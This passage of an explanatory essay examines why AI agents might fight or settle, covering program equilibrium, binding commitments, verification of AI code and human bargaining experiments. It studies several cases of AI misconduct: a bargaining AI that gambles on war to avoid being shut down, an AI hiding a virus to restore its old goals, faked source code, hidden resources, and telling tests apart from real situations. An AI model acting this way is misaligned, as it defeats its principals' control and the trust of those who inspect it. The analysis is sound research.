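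A rival that understood the faction's position might be able to buy it off. If the rival gave the country $54 and the rulers a private $6, the rulers would expect $6 + $27 = $33 from peace, slightly more than from war. To find this deal, the rival has to know who makes the decision and what they stand to lose, not just the odds of the war.

### Whether an AI could be divided

A reader in the 2017 LessWrong discussion noticed that Fearon's argument treats each state as a single agent. The reader wrote that war becomes possible if the part of a state that chooses war can take most of the benefits and leave most of the costs to another part, and that a superintelligence might be divided in the same way.

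Deciders who can shift most of a war's costs onto others still prefer some settlements to war. In the $100 example, suppose the part of A that decides gets 60 percent of whatever A has but pays only 10 percent of A's war costs. War is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = $28 to it, so it will accept any settlement that gives A at least about $47. If the deciders on both sides are like this, the range of settlements both will accept narrows to about $47–$53. To prefer war to every possible deal, the deciders must also gain something from war that peace wouldn't give them, such as a firmer hold on power.

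An AI might consist of thousands of copies running at once. If they all want the same thing for the world, it makes no difference to any of them which copies are in charge, and Powell's problem disappears. The problem could return if their goals refer to themselves, for instance if each copy wants to keep running. Copies that specialise in attacking other systems might then expect a settlement to make them unnecessary. The rest could promise to keep them running, and might be able to show their code to prove they mean it, which human factions can't do.

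An AI that bargains for a person or company can also have different interests from its principal, as a lawyer can from a client. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that when agents have to stop once their resources run out, this threat changes what it is rational for them to do. Suppose a company will shut down its bargaining AI unless the AI gets at least $60, and the AI wants to keep running. If it accepts an offer of $50, it will be shut down, while a war gives it a 50 percent chance of getting $80. It will choose the war, although the company would much rather have the $50 than a gamble worth $30. The AI gambles because of the shutdown rule and not because it likes risk, so the company could remove the problem by changing the rule.

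Making the AI more loyal would solve that problem but not Powell's. An AI that served a ruling faction perfectly would start the same wars the faction would, and might win more of them.

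## Whether AI agents can make binding promises that others can check

Many of the wars described so far happen because one side can't make a believable promise, such as a rising agent's promise to limit its later demands or a lottery loser's promise to accept the result. The LessWrong commenter who thought rational agents would never fight counted the ability to make such promises as part of being rational. Critics agree that this ability would prevent many wars, but they disagree with the commenter mainly because they doubt that real AI systems would have it.

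A binding promise has to hold even when its maker would gain by breaking it, and the other side has to be able to check that it will hold before relying on it. People use courts, hostages and reputations to make such promises credible. AI agents might have another method, because one program can read another's code before either acts.

### Programs that read each other

In the earlier example of a surprise attack, both sides attack and get 0.40 each, although peace would give them 0.50 each. To avoid this, A needs to bind itself to keep the peace only if B does. If A bound itself to peace unconditionally, B would attack and get 0.52. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes conditional commitments as much more powerful than unconditional ones but typically much harder to construct. Conditional commitments can also be circular. If A will keep the peace only if B does, and B only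 if A does, it isn't obvious what either will do.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz suggested leaving the choice to programs. A and B each submit a program, which receives the other program's code as input and then acts. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither agent could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest useful program keeps the peace if the other program's code is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If A and B both submit it, each gets 0.50. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, so B gets 0.40 at most. B therefore has no reason to switch, although attacking was the better choice in the original game.

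CliqueBot is very fragile. One extra space in B's code would cause a war, even if the two programs would otherwise behave identically. AIs from different developers would almost never submit the same text.

A more tolerant program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all logical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will keep the peace with it. If it finds one, it keeps the peace. Otherwise, it attacks. As long as its system of logic never proves anything false, no other program can exploit it.

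It is harder to see what two copies of DupocBot would do when they meet. Each keeps the peace only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's choice depends on what it can prove in turn. This looks like an endless regress that would end with both attacking. In fact both keep the peace, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument then runs as follows:

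1. Let S be the statement that both programs keep the peace.
2. If there is a short enough proof of S, both programs will find it and keep the peace. A proof of S would therefore make S true.
3. The programs' own logic can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the logic can then prove S.
5. Both programs find this proof and keep the peace.

Critch and two colleagues showed in 2022 that this works for programs with a limited search, provided the limit is high enough.

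Duclaux and colleagues reversed DupocBot's burden of proof by studying a program that keeps the peace unless it can prove that the other program will attack. They proved that DupocBot always takes advantage of this program. They also found pairings whose outcomes are still unknown. Sometimes an opponent is peaceful only because its own search for a proof will fail, and a proof of that failure may be longer than DupocBot's limit allows. DupocBot might then attack a program that would have left it alone.

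Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, proved that the players in any two-player game can use conditional commitments to reach any possible result that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself. They reach it in an equilibrium of a larger game, in which they first choose their commitments. In the $100 example with even odds, each side can secure $30 by fighting, so the two sides can reach any split that gives each between $30 and $70. Both players also remain free to make no commitment.

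Clifton uses this theorem to narrow down the causes of war. If two agents have complete information and still have no peaceful equilibrium, either they can't make conditional commitments, or they are fighting over something indivisible and can't draw lots for it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to agents with private information by letting them disclose it conditionally.

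The theorem doesn't specify which split the agents should choose. A war worth $30 to each side also meets its conditions, so war is still a possible equilibrium. Two agents with perfect commitment devices could still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

### Holding a rising agent to its word

A program could in principle avert the preventive war over the data centre. An immediate attack was worth 5.6 to B and 2.4 to A. Both would have done better under a permanent division of 65 percent for B and 35 percent for A, worth 6.5 and 3.5. The division failed because A, once strong, could force B down to 2.4 and keep 7.6.

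Suppose each agent now submits a program that will control its actions in every later period:

- A's program takes 35 percent for ever and never attacks, however strong A becomes, if it can prove that B's program will keep to the same division. Otherwise it fights.
- B's program leaves A 35 percent for ever if it can prove that A's program will never take more. Otherwise it attacks immediately.

If A submits a program that would demand more later, B's program finds no proof and attacks, and A gets 2.4 instead of 3.5. If B submits a program that would break the deal, B gets 5.6 instead of 6.5. Neither gains by switching, so the division holds. The same method would support any permanent share for A between 24 and 44 percent, so the two would have to agree on one.

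Once A is strong, it can still gain 4.1 by breaking the deal. The program helps only if it actually controls A at that point, along with any copies or successors A has made.

B doesn't have to be certain that the program will hold. If it fails to restrain A, B gets 0.65 in the first period and then only its war value, for a total of about 2.8. B does better to accept the deal than to attack if it is at least 76 percent sure of the program. If A settled for 25 percent instead of 35, B would need to be only about 59 percent sure, so an agent that is hard to trust can offset some of the doubt by accepting worse terms. If war would destroy half of the output instead of a fifth, B would need to be only one-third sure of the program before accepting the original deal.

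### How AIs might bind themselves

AI agents have some options that states lack. Clifton points out that an AI could copy itself and let its rival examine the copy until the rival understood the AI's commitments. For example, B could place A's copy in a simulated future in which A is strong and see whether the copy keeps to 35 percent. Two AIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither had to rely on the other's account of its own code.

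An AI might also change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this would sometimes be rational, although an agent normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. The paper gives three conditions: the agent must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

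In the data-centre example, A meets the first two conditions. It could make itself dislike breaking the deal so much that the 4.1 it could gain by doing so would no longer be worth it. Judged by its old goals, A would then get 3.5 from the deal instead of 2.4 from being attacked. Nobody would have to enforce the deal afterwards, since A would no longer want to break it.

Once others know that an AI can do this, refusing to do it looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare the ability to a spell that visibly forces people to tell the truth. If anyone on trial could cast it on themselves, a jury would distrust a defendant who didn't. The same ability also makes concern for reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating, because an AI that has cheated can win back trust by changing its goals.

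Goal changes can also badly hurt the agent that makes them. In one of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance by giving both products equal weight. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so both agree, and the first AI ends up working against the only thing it originally wanted. To prevent this, it should also have bound itself to reject any later change that was worse by its original goals.

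### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

The sceptical reader in the 2017 LessWrong discussion expected AIs to show each other fake source code and thought that even two instances of the same program couldn't rule out cheating. Another reader replied that an AI can't be fooled this way about an agent it builds itself inside a simulated environment, because it can see everything the agent contains, but added that knowing the code isn't the same as knowing what it will do. The commenter who expected peace was confident that superintelligences would find a way to prove their rationality to each other. The sceptic answered that an AI that could produce such a proof could also fake one.

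This answer is too strong if it refers to mathematical proofs. B can check a proof about a program step by step, however clever A is. But the proof covers only the code that A displayed, so B also has to know that this code controls A's weapons.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each agent can replace its program with one that behaves in any way it likes but looks the same to the other side, the equilibrium results, leaving aside random strategies, are exactly those of the original game without programs. In the surprise-attack example, both sides attack, as they would without programs, because reading each other's programs doesn't help if neither side can detect a swap.

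Partial information can help. In computer experiments, the researchers gave eight programs imperfect signals about which opponent they faced. In one version, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent likely to be facing an opponent it would want to cooperate with. When the signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The sharp threshold may partly depend on the choice of programs, and it disappeared when the researchers made a different assumption about pairings they couldn't resolve. But it suggests that better inspection could make little difference until it reaches a certain level, and then make a large one.

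Even if B inspects the right code, A could change it afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions this among the obstacles to program equilibrium. A could also arrange the change in advance. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that hides a virus to restore its current goals later, then sincerely adopts new ones. The changed AI would dislike having the virus as much as its partners would, and might spend a lot of effort searching for it. A could instead submit an honest program for the machines B knows about and keep a copy of itself on others.

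Testing A's behaviour has a similar weakness. B can check how A's copy acts in a thousand simulated situations, but A can behave differently in any situation B didn't test. As Duclaux and colleagues note, tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real situations. A test of whether A would betray B after becoming much stronger is hard to disguise, because A may be able to tell whether it has really become stronger.

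A successor that A and B build together avoids the problem of faked code but not the problem of hidden resources. If A hands over nine-tenths of its computers and hides the rest, the successor will follow the treaty exactly, but A will still be able to attack the successor.

Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) point to cryptographic commitment devices, which people already use to coordinate software agents. Such a device could hold money that A forfeits if it breaks a promise. It works best for assets that exist only inside the system. The data centre is a physical object, and a cryptographic record of who owns it won't stop an attacker.

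### Whether one agent can understand another

Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that developers train large networks without knowing exactly what the networks have learned, so advanced AIs could be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Early writing about AI often assumed that advanced systems would have an elegant design and an explicit list of goals, which a similar system could read. AIs might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because all humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups, while two AIs might have almost nothing in common.

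More intelligence may not be enough to close the gap. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers with billions each can't fully explain how its nervous system works after years of trying. A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested a more basic limit, based on Löb's theorem: an agent can be sure only about agents less powerful than itself. If so, two equally matched rivals could never be completely certain of each other. DupocBot, though only a few lines long, shows that programs of equal power can sometimes prove what they need to know.

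Leskelä suggests that several AIs could get around this by jointly building an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. It would examine each agent and report whether its promises were sincere, but wouldn't need to punish anyone. Because all the agents had built it together, none could easily have biased it. The arbitrator would have to keep growing as the agents did, and running it could take more resources than they gained from trusting each other. Relying on existing trust would take fewer resources. If A can read B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, then A and C can make deals through B. Leskelä considers this only a rough sketch.

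Inspection also has drawbacks for the agent that submits to it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. An AI's code might show a rival how to attack it. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals, but an agent may still be worse off if it can't deceive. They imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which will only raid the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak, and the attacker will destroy it. The AI may prefer the certainty of a raid to an even chance of losing the castle.

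### Why capable AIs might still fail

Clifton's three reasons why even very capable AIs might not disclose enough are also reasons why they might not bind themselves to peace.

An AI that spent months designing a successor able to make believable promises could fall behind a rival that used the time to build weapons or grow faster. Each would then have a reason to delay designing such a successor, even though both would be better off if they did so at the same time.

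AIs may also be able to attack before they are able to commit. Leskelä thinks early AIs could be poor at commitment despite being superhuman in other ways, and that their successors could become good at it after redesigning themselves to be more transparent.

Finally, an agent's willingness to fight may be too complex for anyone to check. Clifton gives the example of two vast AI civilisations in the far future, each of which could learn the other's intentions only by simulating it, which would take a lot of resources.

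Race pressure and bad timing are problems of a transition period, and a world that survived that period might become much more peaceful. That prospect is not very reassuring if the first serious conflict between AIs decides who controls most of the resources.

Clifton warns that a partial gain in credibility could lead to more threats. Suppose, for example, that A can threaten B with an attack that would cost B $40 and A $10 unless B pays $20. If B thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that A would carry out the threat, it expects to lose $12 by refusing, so it refuses, and A has no reason to make the threat. But if A finds a way to bind itself that works 60 percent of the time, B expects to lose $24 by refusing, so it pays.

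If every rival paid, nothing would be destroyed. But if one rival in five refuses all threats on principle, A still profits from threatening everyone, and it carries out the attack in 12 percent of cases. Each attack destroys $50, so the better commitment device raises the two sides' average combined loss from zero to $6 per encounter. If both could bind themselves perfectly, they could agree in advance to make no threats, but real AIs may spend a long time able to bind themselves only imperfectly.

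### What AI systems can verify now

Language models can already read short programs quite well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader.

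Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, each copy saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. Some copies were told to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximise their score. Those told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more and wrote most of the feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

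The researchers then simulated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers took over. Readable code made cooperation possible in these games, but cooperation was not the only stable result.

In these experiments, a program was binding for one match, and the model that wrote it could then write a different one. Only the program was open to inspection, not the model. A rival that wanted to hold a rising AI to a permanent division would need to verify the AI itself or verify that the AI could never replace the program.

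AI has become much better at the kind of proof that DupocBot needs. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of a 159,000-line set of computer-checked proofs about programs that read each other, which took about two months. But they say much work remains to connect these toy programs with large neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. Such judgements could be good enough for many deals, but they lack the guarantee that makes DupocBot impossible to exploit.

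For neural networks, the nearest thing to reading the code is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help identify the parts of a model's internal computation that would let other agents reason about its behaviour. Leskelä is more doubtful, because someone who can interpret an agent's decisions can't necessarily verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. Verification seems especially unlikely when one agent is much more capable than the other. A developer can examine its own models freely, but a rival would probably have less access, and the model's owner might gain a great deal by fooling the rival.

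None of these methods comes close to proving that an advanced AI will keep a promise after it becomes stronger. That doesn't rule out every agreement, since B needed to be only 76 percent sure in the data-centre example, and less if war was more destructive. But B probably couldn't justify even that figure today for an AI that had a strong reason to deceive it.

### Treaties that AI would enforce

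*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay that credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris, argues that powerful AI could also enforce agreements between human governments, and so end wars between rising and declining states. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. Rival great powers have never had an institution they could trust with enough force to do the same. An AI that controlled weapons and reliably followed an agreed set of rules might enforce their agreements, and it could also receive each side's secrets without passing them on.

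The essay acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't by itself show how the model will behave. It also acknowledges that someone could sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that every method of verification must itself be verified. But it argues that states don't need perfect verification. They could train an AI together, inspect each other's systems and keep the weights in joint custody, and they might accept some remaining risk because war would be so much worse. States have signed useful treaties without being able to read the minds of each other's leaders. The essay tentatively suggests that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct such deals.

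It also expects leaders to trust AI more than they do now, because AI systems may be running much of their armed forces and economies by then. Small agreements could lead quickly to larger ones. But a permanent settlement would reflect the distribution of power on the day it was made. If the AIs were loyal to a few political leaders, those leaders could use the settlement to take everything from everyone else.

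Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also describes benefits of binding deals between major powers, but says they may require much more powerful mechanisms than exist today. One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that rising stakes could make states attack before any deal was ready, because none could bear the risk of losing everything, and asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking over. The essay says that designing and checking these agreements could be slow, and that one side might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

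## Whether shared forecasts lead people to settle

Courts enforce settlements, so the two sides in a lawsuit can settle without having to trust each other. Lawsuits are therefore a good place to test whether people settle when they receive the same forecast. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, ran such a test in Mexico City's labour court.

Dismissed workers bring nearly all of this court's cases, usually because an employer hasn't paid them severance, which by law is at least 90 days' wages. More than half of the workers who win a judgment collect nothing, because employers can hide assets or declare bankruptcy. Employers nearly always pay agreed settlements, yet only about 55 percent of cases settle, compared with about 80 percent of similar cases in the United States and 90 percent in Sweden.

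Both sides tended to expect victory. In the first round of hearings that the researchers studied, workers put their chance of winning at 79 percent on average and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68 percent, which adds up to 147 percent. Past cases suggested that the workers' chance was about 41 percent. When estimates conflict this much, a deal is possible only if a trial would use up nearly half of the amount in dispute. Delay alone might use up that much. Cases that went to judgment had taken 2.4 years on average, and at these workers' typical discount rate of 50 percent a year, a peso due in 2.4 years is worth about 38 centavos today.

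### A forecast for each lawsuit

The researchers trained statistical models on thousands of finished cases to predict a new case's outcome from details such as the worker's wage and time in the job. In randomly chosen cases, they gave the people at the hearing a printed forecast for their case and spent about five minutes explaining it. The other cases went ahead as usual. The first phase covered 636 cases at any stage, and the second covered 1,096 cases, mostly at their first hearing. The third involved 1,929 dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer.

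In the first phase, 6 percent of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 11 percent of those with one. In the second, the rates were about 16 and 20 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the version published in 2024, Sadka and colleagues write that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates.

Nearly all of the effect came from the 18 percent of hearings that the worker attended in person. The table combines the first two phases.

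| | Settled that day without a forecast | Settled that day with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worker's lawyer came | 11% | 13% |
| The worker came too | 23% | 38% |

Workers who attend may differ from those who stay away. To correct for this, the researchers used hearing times, which the court assigns at random. Workers were more likely to come to the earliest and latest hearings. The correction hardly changed the result. The researchers also handed out a leaflet that offered free help with negotiating but no forecast, and it had no effect.

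The researchers checked the court's records again after about 42 months, when nearly 90 percent of the cases were over. Many more had settled by then, with or without a forecast. The settlement rate was still about 9 percentage points higher when the worker had heard the forecast than in similar cases without one. The gap had been 15 points on the day of the forecast, and the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting effect of zero. In the third phase, 39 percent of workers without a forecast settled before suing and within two months, and the forecast raised this share by about 6 points.

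### What the lawyers did with the forecast

When a worker with a private lawyer heard the forecast, the chance of settling that day rose by about 20 percentage points. The forecast had no clear effect on workers with public lawyers, who earn a fixed wage and charge their clients nothing, but the study included only 132 of those cases.

Private lawyers typically charge about $100 to file a case and take 30 percent of what the worker recovers, which gives them some reason to want what the client wants. But a typical lawyer in the study had more than 30 open cases and could withstand losing several and waiting years for the rest. A worker who has just lost a job has one case and needs money soon, so the worker may prefer a modest settlement that the lawyer would rather refuse. Sadka and colleagues conclude that the lawyers probably didn't pass the forecast on to clients who weren't there to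 hear it.

This is a milder form of the problem in which a war benefits whoever decides to fight it. If AI agents negotiate for people, a forecast may likewise help more when the clients see it too.

### How much the workers changed their minds

The forecasts didn't make the two sides agree about the odds. In the third phase, workers put their chance of winning at 89 percent before seeing the forecast and about 83 percent afterwards. Only 30 percent of them lowered their estimate. A small change can still help a pair settle if their estimates were only slightly too far apart, but most of the other pairs presumably went on disagreeing. Even when the worker heard the forecast at the hearing, 62 percent of cases didn't settle that day.

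The forecasts seem to have mattered most in weak cases. In the first two phases, 27 percent of cases without a forecast ended in a judgment that brought the worker nothing, compared with 20 percent of cases with one, and settlements were more common with a forecast by about the same margin. Most parties who saw a prediction didn't settle close to it. Only 29 percent of their settlements were within a quarter of the predicted amount, compared with 24 percent in cases where no one had seen a prediction.

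In the second phase, the two sides also received different sheets. Both sheets showed the usual settlement in similar cases, but the worker's showed how often workers who don't settle collect nothing, and the employer's showed how much workers collect when they win. Each side saw the figure most likely to worry it, so this phase tested persuasion as well as a shared forecast. The effect was about as large in the first phase, when both sides got the same sheet.

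The experiment involved real disputes over money the workers badly needed, so it is stronger evidence than a game played for small sums. It supports a modest version of the view that agents who agree on the odds will settle, namely that better forecasts prevent some fights between people who can rely on the deal they make.

### The same evidence and different forecasts

The Mexican forecasts came from a neutral outsider. When people have to make their own, they may disagree even if they have read the same documents. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that randomly assigned volunteers to play plaintiff or defendant, gave both sides the same material about a lawsuit and had them try to negotiate a settlement. Each side tended to forecast a ruling that favoured it and to think a fair settlement would too. The further apart their views were, the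 more often the talks failed.

Babcock and Loewenstein attribute self-serving bias to people giving more weight to evidence that helps their own side. They also report that fewer talks failed when experimenters reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the bias was causing the failures. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found a similar bias among people who negotiate for a living.

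Harsanyi argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, but these volunteers reached different estimates from the same information. An AI agent might avoid the problem more easily than a person can, because it could give the documents to a copy of itself that doesn't know which side the agent is on. But an AI trained to argue for its client might have the same bias as a human lawyer.

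People can also agree about what will happen but disagree about what is fair. In the experiments reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), pairs bargained to end a strike that cost both of them money until they reached a deal. Each side's idea of a fair deal was biased in its own favour, and the size of the bias strongly predicted how long the strike lasted.

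### Fights between people who know each other's strength

In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell both sides how strong each of them is. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, let pairs of students in Munich divide 549 points, worth about 11 euros, or fight over them. In a fight, each side bought units of effort, and its chance of winning equalled its share of the total effort. A unit cost the two sides 4 and 5 points in some pairs, which made them almost equally strong, and 2 and 7 points in others. Both sides knew these costs. The 288 students played 30 rounds each and changed partners at random between rounds.

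For half of the students, a computer proposed a division based on Nash's rule, and they fought if either side refused it. The other students each named the amount they wanted, and a pair fought if its two demands totaled more than 549. Agreements took effect at once, so nobody could break them. The table shows how often they fought.

| | Almost equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
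| The computer proposes a division | 34% | 36% |
| Each side makes a demand | 27% | 53% |

Students who cared only about their points could always have done better by settling. In the very unequal pairs, a fight was worth about 332 points to the strong side and 27 to the weak side, provided both chose their effort well. The computer offered them 427 and 122 to settle.

The rise from 27 to 53 percent supports the view that agents may fight over which settlement to accept. Almost equal sides can both think of splitting the points evenly. But a strong side that expects 332 points from a fight should refuse half of 549, and no other division is as obvious. An outside proposal reduced fighting among the unequal pairs to 36 percent, but the almost equal pairs fought slightly more often with a proposal than without one.

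Clashing demands can't explain why a third of pairs fought instead of accepting the computer's proposal. The weaker side triggered these fights more often, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that some students preferred a bad gamble that might put them ahead to the certainty of finishing behind. Refusing also cost the weaker side little, about 95 points or just under 2 euros on average, and only three of the 30 rounds counted towards the students' pay. Neither explanation applies to an AI agent that doesn't compare itself with its rival and has a lot at stake.

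The students also spent more on fighting than the theory predicts. The very unequal pairs should have spent about 190 points between them, but they spent 282 after a proposal had failed and 228 after their own demands had clashed. Researchers have found such overspending in nearly every experiment of this kind. Both sides knew exactly how strong the other was, but neither could tell how many points a fight would use up or how it would end without predicting how hard the other would choose to fight.

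### Coin flips that the loser can ignore

Powell's costless lottery can replace a fight only if the loser has to accept the result. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the loser doesn't have to. The experiment put 198 students in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round the pair could flip a coin for a prize worth a dollar, but either side could ignore the result and fight for the prize. If both sides fought sensibly, each could expect to make about 25 cents from a fight after paying its costs. A student who lost the flip and accepted the result got nothing, so in theory the loser always fights.

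In practice, losers often gave in. The pairs fought 46 percent of the time when every round began with a free coin flip, 59 percent when both had to choose to see the flip first, and 80 percent when seeing it cost each of them 5 cents.

Students who paid the fee were much more likely to respect the result. Both sides accepted 76 percent of the flips they had paid for, compared with 54 percent of the automatic ones. Paying may have shown that a student meant to keep the peace, or the fee may have deterred students who didn't. But both sides paid in only 26 percent of rounds, so the fee increased fighting overall.

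Repeated dealings probably deterred some of the fighting that enforcement would have prevented. If both students always accepted the coin flip, each would average 50 cents a round instead of 25, so a loser who fought risked losing the higher average. This arrangement can't hold if both students reason strictly and know which round is last. The loser of the thirtieth flip has no later rounds to protect and will fight, so nobody has a reason to give in on the twenty-ninth, and so on back to the first. The students mostly didn't reason like this, although their behaviour did change near the end. An AI agent that reasoned this way might fight more than the students did.

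Herbst and colleagues cite an experiment in which somewhat unequal pairs could bind themselves to a fair coin flip and still fought 40 percent of the time. Even odds can give the stronger side less than it expects from fighting. In the very unequal pairs from Munich, a fair flip for the 549 points would be worth about 275 to the stronger side, which could expect 332 from a fight. Powell's lottery avoids this problem by using the same odds as the war. The stronger side can also accept a payment instead. In the experiments in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), larger payments made fights less likely.

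### Shifting power in the laboratory

Fearon's theory of preventive war implies that a longer future makes a fight more likely when power is about to shift. Tingley tested this with 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future*. In each round, player A offered player B part of a prize worth 1 point, and B could accept or fight. A fight took 0.2 points from each side and gave the winner the prize in every later round. A had a 30 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70 percent chance from the second round on.

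Half of the students played a version in which each round had a 70 percent chance of leading to another. Fighting at once was then worth about 2.1 points to B. Even if A gave B the whole prize in the first round, waiting was worth only about 1.6 points, so B should have refused every first offer. The other half played with a 30 percent chance of another round. Later rounds mattered less to them, and B should have accepted any first offer of at least 73 percent of the prize.

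The first time through, B refused a little over half of the first offers whether the future was long or short. The second time, B refused 63 percent of them when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer among offers of 70 percent or more. B refused 61 percent of these when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short.

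Pairs fought more often when the future was long, as Fearon's theory predicts, but it predicts the rates of fighting poorly. With a short future, A should have made an acceptable offer and B should have taken it, but half of the pairs fought. This was partly because A's offers averaged only 63 percent of the prize, even the second time. With a long future, every pair should have fought, but more than a third didn't.

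### Fighting to stop paying for weapons

A long future can lead to fighting even when neither side is growing stronger. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had 72 students at UCLA choose between splitting 100 points evenly and fighting for them at even odds. Each side paid 30 points for arms before the choice. A fight destroyed another 30 points, but the winner received 100 points in every later round without paying for arms, and the loser received nothing. If the pair chose to split, the split held in every later round, but both had to keep paying for arms.

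| Chance of another round | Each expects from splitting | Each expects from a fight | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 92% |

These results fit the argument that deterrence can cost more than a war. The students knew the odds and could trust that the division of the prize would hold, but they had no way to agree to disarm, which would have gained each of them 200 points in the last row.

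In the first row, where there were no later rounds, students chose to fight only 27 percent of the time, but about half of the pairs fought because either side could start a fight alone. In *Why Go to Court?*, McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) extend the theory to lawsuits and argue that going to trial can be rational even when neither side has private information.

Better knowledge of a rival's weapons may make peace less stable. In a laboratory arms race reported by Abbink (2019), the player with more weapons could strike and destroy the other player's ability to retaliate, along with nearly all of their earnings. Deterrence worked better when the players couldn't see each other's weapons, perhaps because they couldn't be sure who had more.

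### Whether experience makes people more peaceful

Most of these students earned between $15 and $35 for a session, and political leaders might behave differently. Tingley notes that one earlier study found differences in how students and military officers gather information, but sees no clear reason why officers would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. People who decide in groups may be more aggressive than students deciding alone. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, held the expected gains from fighting constant and found that people chose conflict more often when they would fight as part of a group.

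For AI agents, the more useful comparison is between people who understand the game well and people who don't. With practice, Tingley's students played closer to the theory, which meant fighting more when the future was long. Tingley also ran the long version with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games that covered how repeated dealings can support cooperation. The students who had heard the lecture were no more peaceful than the others, and were about 9 percentage points more likely to refuse a first offer, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

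If AI agents follow their interests more closely than students do, they should fight less than the pairs in Munich, who could rely on any deal they accepted and were worse off if they refused one. But they should fight more than Tingley's students when power is about to shift and nothing holds the stronger side to a deal. They may be less willing than Kimbrough's students to accept losing a coin flip when nobody enforces the result.

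## How current AI models behave when they can fight or make a deal

Researchers have begun to test language models in games much like the ones the students played. They can run hundreds of games at little cost and have the model write out reasons before each move. Those reasons may not reflect how the model chose, but researchers can check whether they change along with its behaviour.

### Attack or do nothing

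In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model face each other in a very simple conflict. In each period, both agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after the first attack. Each agent's outcomes rank as in the earlier example of a surprise attack, from best to worst: attacking alone, peace, a war in which both attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin gave the agents no numbers in the prompt and told them that the game would last for an unknown number of periods, although it always stopped after ten if neither had attacked.

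Four models each played 20 games of this basic version and 20 of each of three variations. In the first variation there was a third agent, in the second the agents knew there were exactly ten periods, and in the third they could send non-binding public messages. The table shows how many games ended in war.

| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
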